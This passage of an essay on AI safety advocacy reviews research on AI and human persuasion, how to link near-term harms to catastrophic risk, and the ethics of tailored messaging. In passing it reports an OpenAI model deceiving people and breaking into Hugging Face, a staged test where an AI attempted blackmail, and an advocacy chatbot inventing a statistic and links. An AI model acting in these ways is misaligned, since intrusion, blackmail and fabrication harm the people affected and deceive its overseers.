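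In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script about the scientific consensus to US residents in brief conversations at their doors. The result is encouraging for advocates who want to explain something unfamiliar in person. But the experiment involved only 158 people. If half of them had been a control group, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would have been about 16 points. Reading out a brief script is also much closer to handing someone a leaflet than to deep canvassing.

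### Chatbots against expert persuaders

An advocate who can't afford canvassers might use a chatbot instead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person discussed one of ten British policy questions, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether the other party was human. The table shows how far each kind of human moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

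| Human persuader | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(Hackenburg and colleagues estimated some of the leads in different ways, so the rows don't all add up to the same total.)

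The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost to the AI even after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have said at each point in their own earlier conversations.

The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different kinds of persuader, those who made more factual claims per conversation were more persuasive. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on information. That fits poorly with the research on deep canvassing, but the persuaders chose their own methods, so the more skilled ones may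 have preferred facts.

The last experiment tested behaviour. People chatted with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

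The conditions also favoured the AI. The canvassers, who normally talk to people face to face, had to type, and they were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive to the farmer than his neighbour.

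The participants were also paid to chat. Outside a study, an advocate would have to get the farmer's attention first. Chen and colleagues included the expense of getting people's attention when they estimated that winning over one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they thought ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale. Newer chatbots may be more persuasive than those available when the estimates were made in 2025, but it isn't obvious that they are any better at getting a stranger to start a conversation.

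### People dislike being canvassed by a machine

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about how they feel about such outreach. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

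Americans rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human on a seven-point scale, and judged the organisation behind it 0.55 points more harshly. British people reacted similarly. An openly persuasive campaign also did worse than an informative one, especially on how much people felt it threatened their freedom to think for themselves. On average, using a chatbot made no difference to people's willingness to take part, which was lukewarm.

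The penalty for using AI was larger among people who saw AI as risky. That is awkward for an organisation that warns about AI, because the people most open to its message may be the ones who most resent getting it from a chatbot. Using a chatbot to warn people about AI would also look inconsistent.

However, disliking the messenger doesn't seem to make people resist the message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or admitted to being an AI. An advocate could therefore persuade people about safety tests and still damage her organisation's reputation, which matters if she wants them to listen to her again next year.

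### Samin's chatbot

At least one advocate has already built a chatbot to argue that AI could kill everyone. Mikhail Samin (2025) introduced it to the Effective Altruism Forum in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In conversations with people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, he could usually tell from their questions what information they were missing, and he would then supply it in a way they would find intuitive. The chatbot is meant to do the same, and he judged about a third of its responses "basically perfect".

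After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Samin reported 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10.

We can learn very little from these numbers. Samin worried that the people who leave a rating may be unusual. Some gave zero because they already agreed, which lowers the average, while some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings even though their minds had presumably not changed, which raises it. Another commenter pointed out that a high rating doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. There was no control group or follow-up survey. Samin could fix most of this by randomly assigning a few hundred people to talk to his chatbot or to one that discusses something else, and asking them about AI risk before and after the conversation.

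A commenter called titotal made a more serious complaint, that the chatbot had attributed a figure of 69 per cent and a passage to a paper that contained neither, and had supplied links that led nowhere. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the page warned users about invented links, that such questions came up rarely and that nobody had designed the chatbot to make up facts in its favour. He added that in the same conversation it had made clear that surveys don't show that most machine learning researchers expect extinction.

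That is a fair defence of Samin's intentions, but it doesn't help someone who believes the invented figure, and a farmer is unlikely to look up the paper. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

Ian Turner, another commenter, asked whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. Samin answered that it does depend on being right, because the conversations are overwhelmingly about the actual arguments and the chatbot's arguments are valid. But he was concerned that somebody could change the prompt to argue for anything, true or not, so he shares it only with a few organisations he trusts.

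In the second part of his answer, he concedes most of the first. If the chatbot could argue for anything with a different prompt, the method doesn't depend on being right. The research also supports Turner. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and in their own experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Keeping one prompt private offers limited protection, since other people can write their own. Even if a proper trial found that Samin's chatbot changed many minds, that wouldn't be evidence that its conclusion is true.

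### Older listeners

Most of these experiments recruited people online, which probably leaves out many of the older people an advocate would find hardest to reach. In the study of AI labels, the average age was 40 and only 20 per cent of participants supported the Republicans, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. The study's reassuring result may not apply to older conservatives.

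Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 demographic, political and psychological groups and found a clear lead for the AI in 45 of them. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Many older people are unsure about AI, so they might be more open than average to a chatbot's arguments about it. But fewer than a quarter of Americans over 65 use chatbots.

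Advocates may also be making their own work harder. If they have taught the farmer that a machine can imitate his grandson's voice, he has good reason to distrust a friendly message from an unfamiliar chatbot, or a call from a stranger who wants to exchange personal stories. A neighbour or pastor can at least get him to listen. That may be the best reason to use a familiar messenger, even if the same words from a stranger would persuade him just as well once he listened.

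## Does concern about jobs or children lead people to take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Concern about jobs or children probably isn't enough by itself to make people take catastrophic AI risk seriously. In focus groups in July 2026, conservatives heard a script that began with AI's present harms and still weren't convinced by warnings of catastrophe. Participants in a later round found the danger more plausible after hearing about a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. But participants supported several safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so advocates may be able to win some laws without changing anyone's mind about catastrophic risk.

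Advocates disagree about whether to use concern about jobs or children to draw attention to catastrophic AI risk. For a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety advocates are now also making social media videos for the general public. Since the public tends to rank extinction last among its worries about AI, some advocates want to start with the harms people already care about.

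### The case for starting with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the argument most fully. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, and angry parents demand that politicians act. A legislature could respond by requiring independent audits and safety tests before release, imposing liability for harm, and protecting whistleblowers. Once the government has inspectors and reporting rules, it can also use them to look for systems that could help someone build a weapon.

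The researchers call this kind of pressure "policy demand". They compare it to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security, which had little in common, became a single political cause called "the environment". They don't claim the same will happen with AI, and they warn that a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which might calm the public without giving the government any new ability to handle larger dangers.

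*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology entrepreneur, cites a British precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original problem, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

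The example shows that a law can be extended beyond the harm that inspired it. But the extensions the post describes, such as rules on deepfakes and intimate images, also dealt with harms that had already happened to identifiable people. Extending a law to a catastrophe that hasn't happened may be much harder. The post itself calls the move from narrow harms to frontier safeguards "unproven".

California is a closer precedent. In 2025 its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another that makes leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But these were separate laws, so we can't tell whether concern about children helped the catastrophic risk law pass.

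The same post describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index only shows how the harms compare with each other, as MaxDiff does. Jobs did much worse than in the American MaxDiff ranking, where they came first.

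### The case against

The researcher and writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would soon stop serving its founders' purpose. Movements need simple, lasting demands, but useful AI safety policies change with the technology. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction falling.

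Leicht expects such a movement to attract people who care about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies, and those concerns to become its main focus. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about catastrophic risk. He also worries that organised campaigns would make genuine public support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to block state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition influenced politicians because they believed it was real.

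Leicht doesn't oppose campaigns on near-term harms, but he wants small groups to run them, each sticking to one issue. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Trippenbach and colleagues cite his article with approval, because they don't want a movement devoted only to AI safety either. They disagree with him about whether to join the issues together. Leicht would let a parents' group campaign only on its own issue, while Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as a sign that AI as a whole needs governing.

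Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and also worries about catastrophic risk, makes a similar objection about data centres. He fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate AI models. Once a politician has passed a ban and taken the credit, a bill on AI models may look unnecessary.

A ban might also achieve very little. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. In a Heatmap poll, very few people who opposed data centres gave reasons related to AI safety. That fits the Annenberg surveys, in which opposition to data centres rose sharply during 2026 while support for regulating AI barely changed.

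Masley says he could be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026. According to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), the bill would let construction resume only when AI was safe and effective, workers shared the gains, and data centres no longer raised electricity prices or damaged communities and the environment. The bill combines AI safety with everyday concerns, but someone who supported it because of electricity prices might accept losing the safety condition.

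Others on the safety side think keeping their distance would be a mistake. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that correcting people's worries about data centres sounds condescending and does the cause more harm than good. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that safety advocates are few and need allies. But it also describes the two camps on opposite sides of a congressional primary in North Carolina, where a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed.

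### What happened when focus groups heard about both

The most direct evidence comes from the dial tests that Engagious held on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then turned to newer problems and to future catastrophes, and ended with six rules:

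- The federal Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would restrict exports of AI chips more tightly.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. In the second round, some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

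The first script justified fear of catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotes with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, including the OpenAI model's deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

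Engagious had expected that talking about present harms would give speakers the credibility to raise catastrophic ones. The first round counts against this, at least for conservatives, who heard about jobs and children and remained unconvinced. The second round suggests that they needed evidence of the catastrophic harms themselves.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. Nobody heard the Hugging Face story without the present harms, so we can't tell whether opening with those harms helped. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't think applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Any of these changes could have helped, and the groups in the second round might have been easier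 to persuade from the start.

Engagious reports no sample size, control group or later follow-up. It also does not name a sponsor, and no public source seems to identify one. The sponsor's identity matters because a client who wanted safety rules would have liked these results. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI and reports that many of the script's arguments were weak. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, but a company that believed those promises might have written a better script.

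An advocate could test the strategy by randomly assigning people to four groups. One would read about jobs and children, another about Hugging Face, a third about both and a fourth about neither. Everyone would then say how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether they supported safety tests. If the third group was no more worried about catastrophe than the second, the opening about jobs and children added nothing. Measuring that difference to within 3 percentage points would take about 2,100 people in each group.

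### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of the safety movement often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

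The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, since people who saw the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

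The result suggests that the advocate can mention catastrophe without making the farmer care less about scams, but she wants to know whether talking about scams makes him more worried about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could help answer this because some participants saw only headlines about immediate harms. Their article gives no estimate of how those headlines affected concern about existential risk, but the data are public, so another researcher could calculate one.

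There is a hint that narrower worries about AI can spread to larger ones. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read a warning about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, though that is very different from believing that AI might escape human control. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's result to argue that concerns about AI generally add to each other. The result fits that view, but it covers only one direction.

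Institutions may behave differently from individuals, who can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, because legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that existential risk has drawn political attention away from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the headline experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. The experiments also don't test Masley's worry about data centres, which is that politicians will pass one AI law and stop.

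Some audiences don't need to hear about near-term harms first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion at a public event at Harvard. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. But there was no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk, with a median estimate already at 50 per cent, are very unlike the farmer.

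### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. People could give more than one reason.

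| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of the people who gave the most common reason were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. They might well have supported a law on safety tests, much as participants in the dial tests supported rules without fearing a catastrophe. An advocate can avoid this objection by leaving out the comparison.

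Younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent, against 28 per cent of older people), and many who gave this reason mentioned climate change. Older people were more likely to say that AI wouldn't cause extinction (28 per cent, against 19). But the median age of those who disagreed was 30, so "older" means over about 30. Rethink Priorities describes these comparisons as exploratory and didn't weight the sample to match the population, so the comparisons are poor evidence about retired farmers.

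The answers also date from 2023. One person doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Someone else asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous computer. An advocate in 2026 can answer the claim that AI isn't a threat yet by describing what happened at Hugging Face, which may be why that story worked so well in the dial tests. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* suggests that vivid stories, especially ones with a human face, may raise concern. But the person who thought climate change was more urgent might still think so after hearing the Hugging Face story.

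### Which laws serve both concerns?

The strategy can work even if the farmer never comes to fear a catastrophe, as long as the law he wants for his own reasons also makes one less likely, which some laws do much better than others.

| What the law mainly addresses | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both | Independent safety tests before release; compulsory reports of dangerous incidents |
| Near-term harms | Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI; local control over data centres |
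| Catastrophic risk | A way to shut down AI systems in an emergency; a binding international agreement on advanced AI |

MF Strategies' *The Impact* cites a June 2026 poll by Data for Progress in which 74 per cent of voters wanted job training for workers displaced by AI, along with public jobs programmes. A politician could respond to worries about jobs by funding such training without changing how AI systems are tested. By contrast, some conservative men in the dial tests feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. So worries about a foreign rival can lead conservatives to support a law aimed at catastrophic risk.

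Even the laws in the first row serve both concerns only if legislators write them to cover both. After a teenager's suicide, a legislature might require companies to test how chatbots respond to users who talk about harming themselves. Such tests could save lives, but they wouldn't show whether a system can break into other companies' computers. Similarly, an incident law could cover injuries to customers but not an AI system's escape during a company's internal tests.

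Nobody seems to have measured whether people who support safety tests because of scams or job losses lose interest once those problems ease. The Online Safety Act suggests that some laws can last, since Parliament refused to repeal it after more than half a million people signed a petition against it. But children were still using the internet, so the Act's supporters still had their original reason to defend it. The advocate's law would be more vulnerable, because the farmer would still get everything he had asked for if a company persuaded legislators to limit the tests to scams and products for children.

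## Is it honest to give different audiences different reasons?

In spring 2026, a volunteer for Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, posted *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* on LessWrong. The volunteer estimates that about 90 per cent of voters had the full conversation, and reports that they didn't balk even at phrases such as "we could lose control over it". The volunteer had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue catch on like this.

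A commenter objected that these voters weren't talking about existential risk. The commenter argued that most people who dislike AI dislike how companies, governments and employers use it. On this view, ordinary people take "losing control" to mean their own lack of say over these institutions. The commenter compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers actually worry that people keep believing in UFOs.

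If the commenter is right, the canvasser and the voter have misunderstood each other even though neither has said anything false. The canvasser thinks the voter has agreed that AI developers might build something they can't control, while the voter thinks she has agreed that technology companies have too much power over her.

The canvasser conceded part of this. The canvasser didn't bring up paperclips or probabilities of doom, or ask anyone to say they worried more about extinction than unemployment. The conversations led to a candidate who wanted, among other things, "accountability for mass damages". The canvasser also thought allies don't need to share the same beliefs, since UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both want better telescopes.

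Polling partly supports the canvasser. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. So the idea of an AI catastrophe isn't as foreign to voters as the commenter supposed, though only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. But this doesn't show what people in Manhattan understood by "lose control". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. It's unclear what those respondents understood by the phrase, either. The canvasser could have asked voters who or what they thought might end up in control.

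The telescope argument is good as long as both sides want the same thing. A voter who fears companies and a canvasser who fears machines can both support making AI companies pay for disasters. But the canvasser noticed that the alliance would break down over a complete halt to AI development, which would now cause a recession and divide people who worry about jobs from people who worry about extinction. If the canvasser ever asked these voters to support a halt, what they thought they had agreed to would matter a great deal.

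Bores lost the Democratic primary (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*), but that doesn't settle the argument either way. The canvasser was also optimistic mainly about college-educated voters. The only rural evidence in the post came from a cousin, a county commissioner, who had seen farmers turn up at meetings to oppose data centres.

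### Arguing from beliefs you don't share

Unlike the canvasser, an advocate who uses moral reframing may not believe what they are saying. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls described an honest way of arguing from other people's beliefs, which he called "reasoning from conjecture".

Rawls wanted to know how people with very different religions, or none, can share a government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that his answer rests on the idea that the rules people live under should be justifiable to everyone who is supposed to obey them. Someone who reasons from conjecture guesses at another person's basic beliefs and tries to show that those beliefs allow a political principle the person thought they ruled out. For example, an atheist could suggest to a believer that religious tolerance is a limit God has placed on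 human liberty. She is offering a reason the believer could hold, without claiming that God exists.

Rawls insists that conjecture must be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker must explain openly what she is doing and say that she doesn't hold the beliefs she is arguing from. Rawls says her aim is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly her own.

The advocate could meet these conditions in two sentences. She might tell the farmer, "I'm not religious, but you've said that people answer to God for what they make. If that's so, shouldn't somebody inspect these machines before a company sells them?" She commits herself only to the claim that his belief would support inspections. The farmer can reply that she has misread his faith, because in his church people answer to God directly and don't need an inspector from Washington.

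Rawls wanted to show people that they could accept constitutional principles such as freedom of conscience, which are more basic than a law on safety tests. But his conditions seem at least as reasonable for an ordinary law, where a speaker has more to gain from ignoring them.

Rawls also answers the objection that people should always give what they regard as the true and deepest reasons for their political views, a rule that would forbid much tailoring. He thinks citizens may set those reasons aside and argue from political values that others can share. The advocate therefore has no general duty to begin with what worries her most.

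But Rawls wouldn't have approved of a campaign that used only tailored arguments. He says that justifying something to each group separately doesn't give all citizens a shared justification. He would let people bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided that in due course they also give sufficient reasons based on political values. He thought the civil rights movement met this condition, despite its religious roots, because its doctrines supported basic constitutional values. By the same standard, an organisation could offer evangelicals and Muslims separate courses on AI as long as it also made a case that either group, or an atheist, could assess. For example, it might argue that companies shouldn't expose people to serious dangers without letting anyone check.

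*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) develops Rawls's brief remarks into a fuller defence. It answers three objections, about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

All three problems apply to an atheist from San Francisco speaking in a rural church. She can deal with the first fairly well by saying that she doesn't share the congregation's beliefs, so she isn't pretending to. The other two are harder, because she would be telling a community what its own tradition implies after perhaps a week of reading about it. She can reduce the problem by asking them what it implies and accepting their answer. It would be even better to find a member of the tradition who already agrees with her, if she can do so honestly.

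### Three accounts of manipulation

Openness rules out the worst kinds of tailoring, but hardly any campaign leaflets explain their strategy. To judge ordinary messages, we need some idea of what makes influence manipulative. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion does that too, so manipulation must involve something more.

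Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this definition is very narrow. Most people would call guilt trips, nagging and stoking a fear manipulative, even though the victim can still reason.

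Another approach is to ask whether the persuader exploits a weakness, such as a fear, a bias or misplaced trust. One version treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which criticises this view but calls it the most influential, describes a manipulator as someone who tries to make another person believe, want or feel something that breaks the norms as the manipulator herself sees them. The test therefore depends on the advocate's own opinion. If she makes the farmer more frightened than she thinks the facts justify, she is manipulating him, even if she turns out to have underestimated the danger.

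The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits deception well but not nagging, because people know when they are being nagged. Other philosophers reply that the influencer's intention may have to be hidden, rather than the influence itself. The farmer can see that a leaflet is meant to persuade him, but he may not examine it carefully if he is wrong about what its sender wants.

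The table applies these accounts to five things the advocate might do.

| What the advocate does | Bypasses reason? | Exploits a weakness? | Hidden influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the true reason most relevant to the listener | No | No | No |
| Uses religious language she doesn't believe | No | Yes, misplaced trust | Yes, her beliefs |
| Leads with jobs but cares most about extinction | No | Only if she exaggerates | Her motive, until she mentions it |
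| Pays a local speaker and doesn't say so | No | Yes, trust in a neighbour | Yes, the payment |
| Frightens older people about scams to win support for an unrelated rule | Partly | Yes, fear | Yes, the missing connection |

The first column hardly separates the cases, so the idea of bypassing reason isn't much help here. The other two columns separate them better, although some of the answers depend on details.

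### Choosing a relevant reason

The advocate tells the farmer about scams and the graduate student about AI escaping human control. If she believes both arguments and both support the law, she does nothing wrong under any of the three accounts. She could argue that every conversation has to start somewhere.

That defence is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the case of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that didn't entitle him to bump his rival on purpose. Similarly, the advocate has to put some fact first, but that doesn't excuse picking facts to stop the farmer from thinking the matter through. Even accurate facts can mislead if she selects them badly. If she knows that the tests would raise the price of software he uses, and expects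 him to care, she should tell him.

The reason must also support this particular law. The advocate's law would cover only the most advanced AI systems, but a scammer can copy a grandchild's voice with an older program. If she knows this, the scam story isn't a good argument for her law, even if it is true and frightening. She could add a rule on voice cloning or choose a different example, such as the staged test in which an AI system tried to blackmail a user.

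### Borrowed religious language

Suppose the advocate, an atheist, tells a congregation that AI is a false god and that "we" must not bow down to it. She is relying on her listeners' reason, not bypassing it. She expects them to infer that she shares their faith, so she probably cares about what they care about, so they can trust her judgment. She knows that the first step, that she shares their faith, is false.

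Rawls's conditions rule out this case most clearly, and it could easily arise because few effective altruists are religious. She could make her appeal honest with a small change, by saying that many Christians see a danger of idolatry in the way people talk about AI and that she has reached the same practical conclusion by another route. Joseph Hutchinson can preach from the Book of Revelation without this preface because he believes in it.

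### Jobs first, extinction later

Many advocates who talk about jobs worry more about catastrophe, but raising the lesser worry first isn't deceptive in itself. The script that Engagious tested began with present harms and then stated the catastrophic risks, so anyone who heard it to the end would know what its writers feared. The post arguing that extinction is the wrong first sentence also states that the order doesn't make the risk smaller.

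An advocate who never gets to the second part is harder to judge. In her favour, the strength of an argument about jobs depends on its evidence, not her motives. But the farmer is also relying on her to know which laws would help him and to tell him if a law changes.

*Motive Matters* discusses a related problem with sincerity in politics. When someone's private motives and stated reasons lead to the same conclusion, it may not matter much which of them moved her, so the paper looks at cases where they diverge. One example is a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and who otherwise wouldn't oppose it, or not as strongly. Other people have respectable arguments for his position, but he isn't honestly exchanging reasons in the way Rawls had in mind.

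The advocate's motive is far more creditable, but it can also differ from the reason she gives. Suppose a bill contains both safety tests and money to retrain workers, and its opponents offer to pass one without the other. The farmer, who joined because of his grandson's job, would keep the retraining, while the advocate would keep the tests. He ought to know this before he lets her negotiate for him. He would have less need to know her motive if the bill contained only tests and she had good reason to think they would protect jobs.

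The campaign against Bores shows how a true fact can mislead people about the motive of whoever cites it. The blog post *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on advertisements that attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir. Bores had worked there, though Klein considered the rest of the attack untrue. But one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the group behind the advertisements, was a Palantir co-founder. A voter who disliked Palantir might have assumed that the group did too.

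### A paid neighbour

An advocate may have good reasons to pay a retired sheriff to speak about safety tests, since the sheriff has to drive to the meetings and take time to learn the subject. If he believes what he says, being paid doesn't make it false.

But the sheriff's neighbours may be listening partly because they think he has nothing to gain. By hiding the payment, the advocate withholds a fact they would use to judge him and can't easily find out for themselves. Nobody could object if the sheriff began by saying that an AI safety group was paying his expenses and that he had told the group he would say what he liked.

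Disclosure may also weaken persuasion less than advocates fear. AI-written messages still persuaded people when labelled, and microtargeted messages still persuaded people who had been warned about microtargeting. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of a neighbour who discloses being paid.

Safety advocates, like their opponents, may have something to disclose. At a debate in the Manhattan race, Micah Lasher, one of Bores's rivals, accused him of telling voters "half the story" about money from AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Lasher said Bores talked about an AI company spending millions to defeat him but not about Anthropic, which was spending a million dollars to elect him. Lasher wanted to win the seat himself, but a voter deciding whether Bores was independent of the industry would want to know about both companies' spending.

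AI makes it possible to hide the messenger entirely. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes campaigns whose bots, trained to sound like the candidate, exchange personalised texts with voters. If a bot doesn't identify itself, a voter may think the candidate has taken the time to write to her.

### Fear of scams and an unrelated rule

In the last case, the advocate sends older people a leaflet about criminals who imitate their grandchildren, then asks them to support tighter limits on exports of AI chips. She wants the limits for other reasons and knows they won't stop the criminals.

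She is exploiting the reader's fear. She wants him to treat it as a reason for a rule that she knows won't help, and she hides that fact and hopes he will be too alarmed to notice. This is wrong even if everything in the leaflet is true and its warning about scams saves somebody's savings.

The canvasser for Bores described something milder in a comment. People tend to mix up recession with apocalypse, the canvasser wrote, so advocates can move from mass unemployment to safety testing, "even though that's not directly relevant to unemployment". This shift is harmless if the canvasser says that safety testing addresses a different danger. But if the voter ends up believing that the tests will protect her job, the canvasser has knowingly taken advantage of her confusion.

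### How persuaders feel about it

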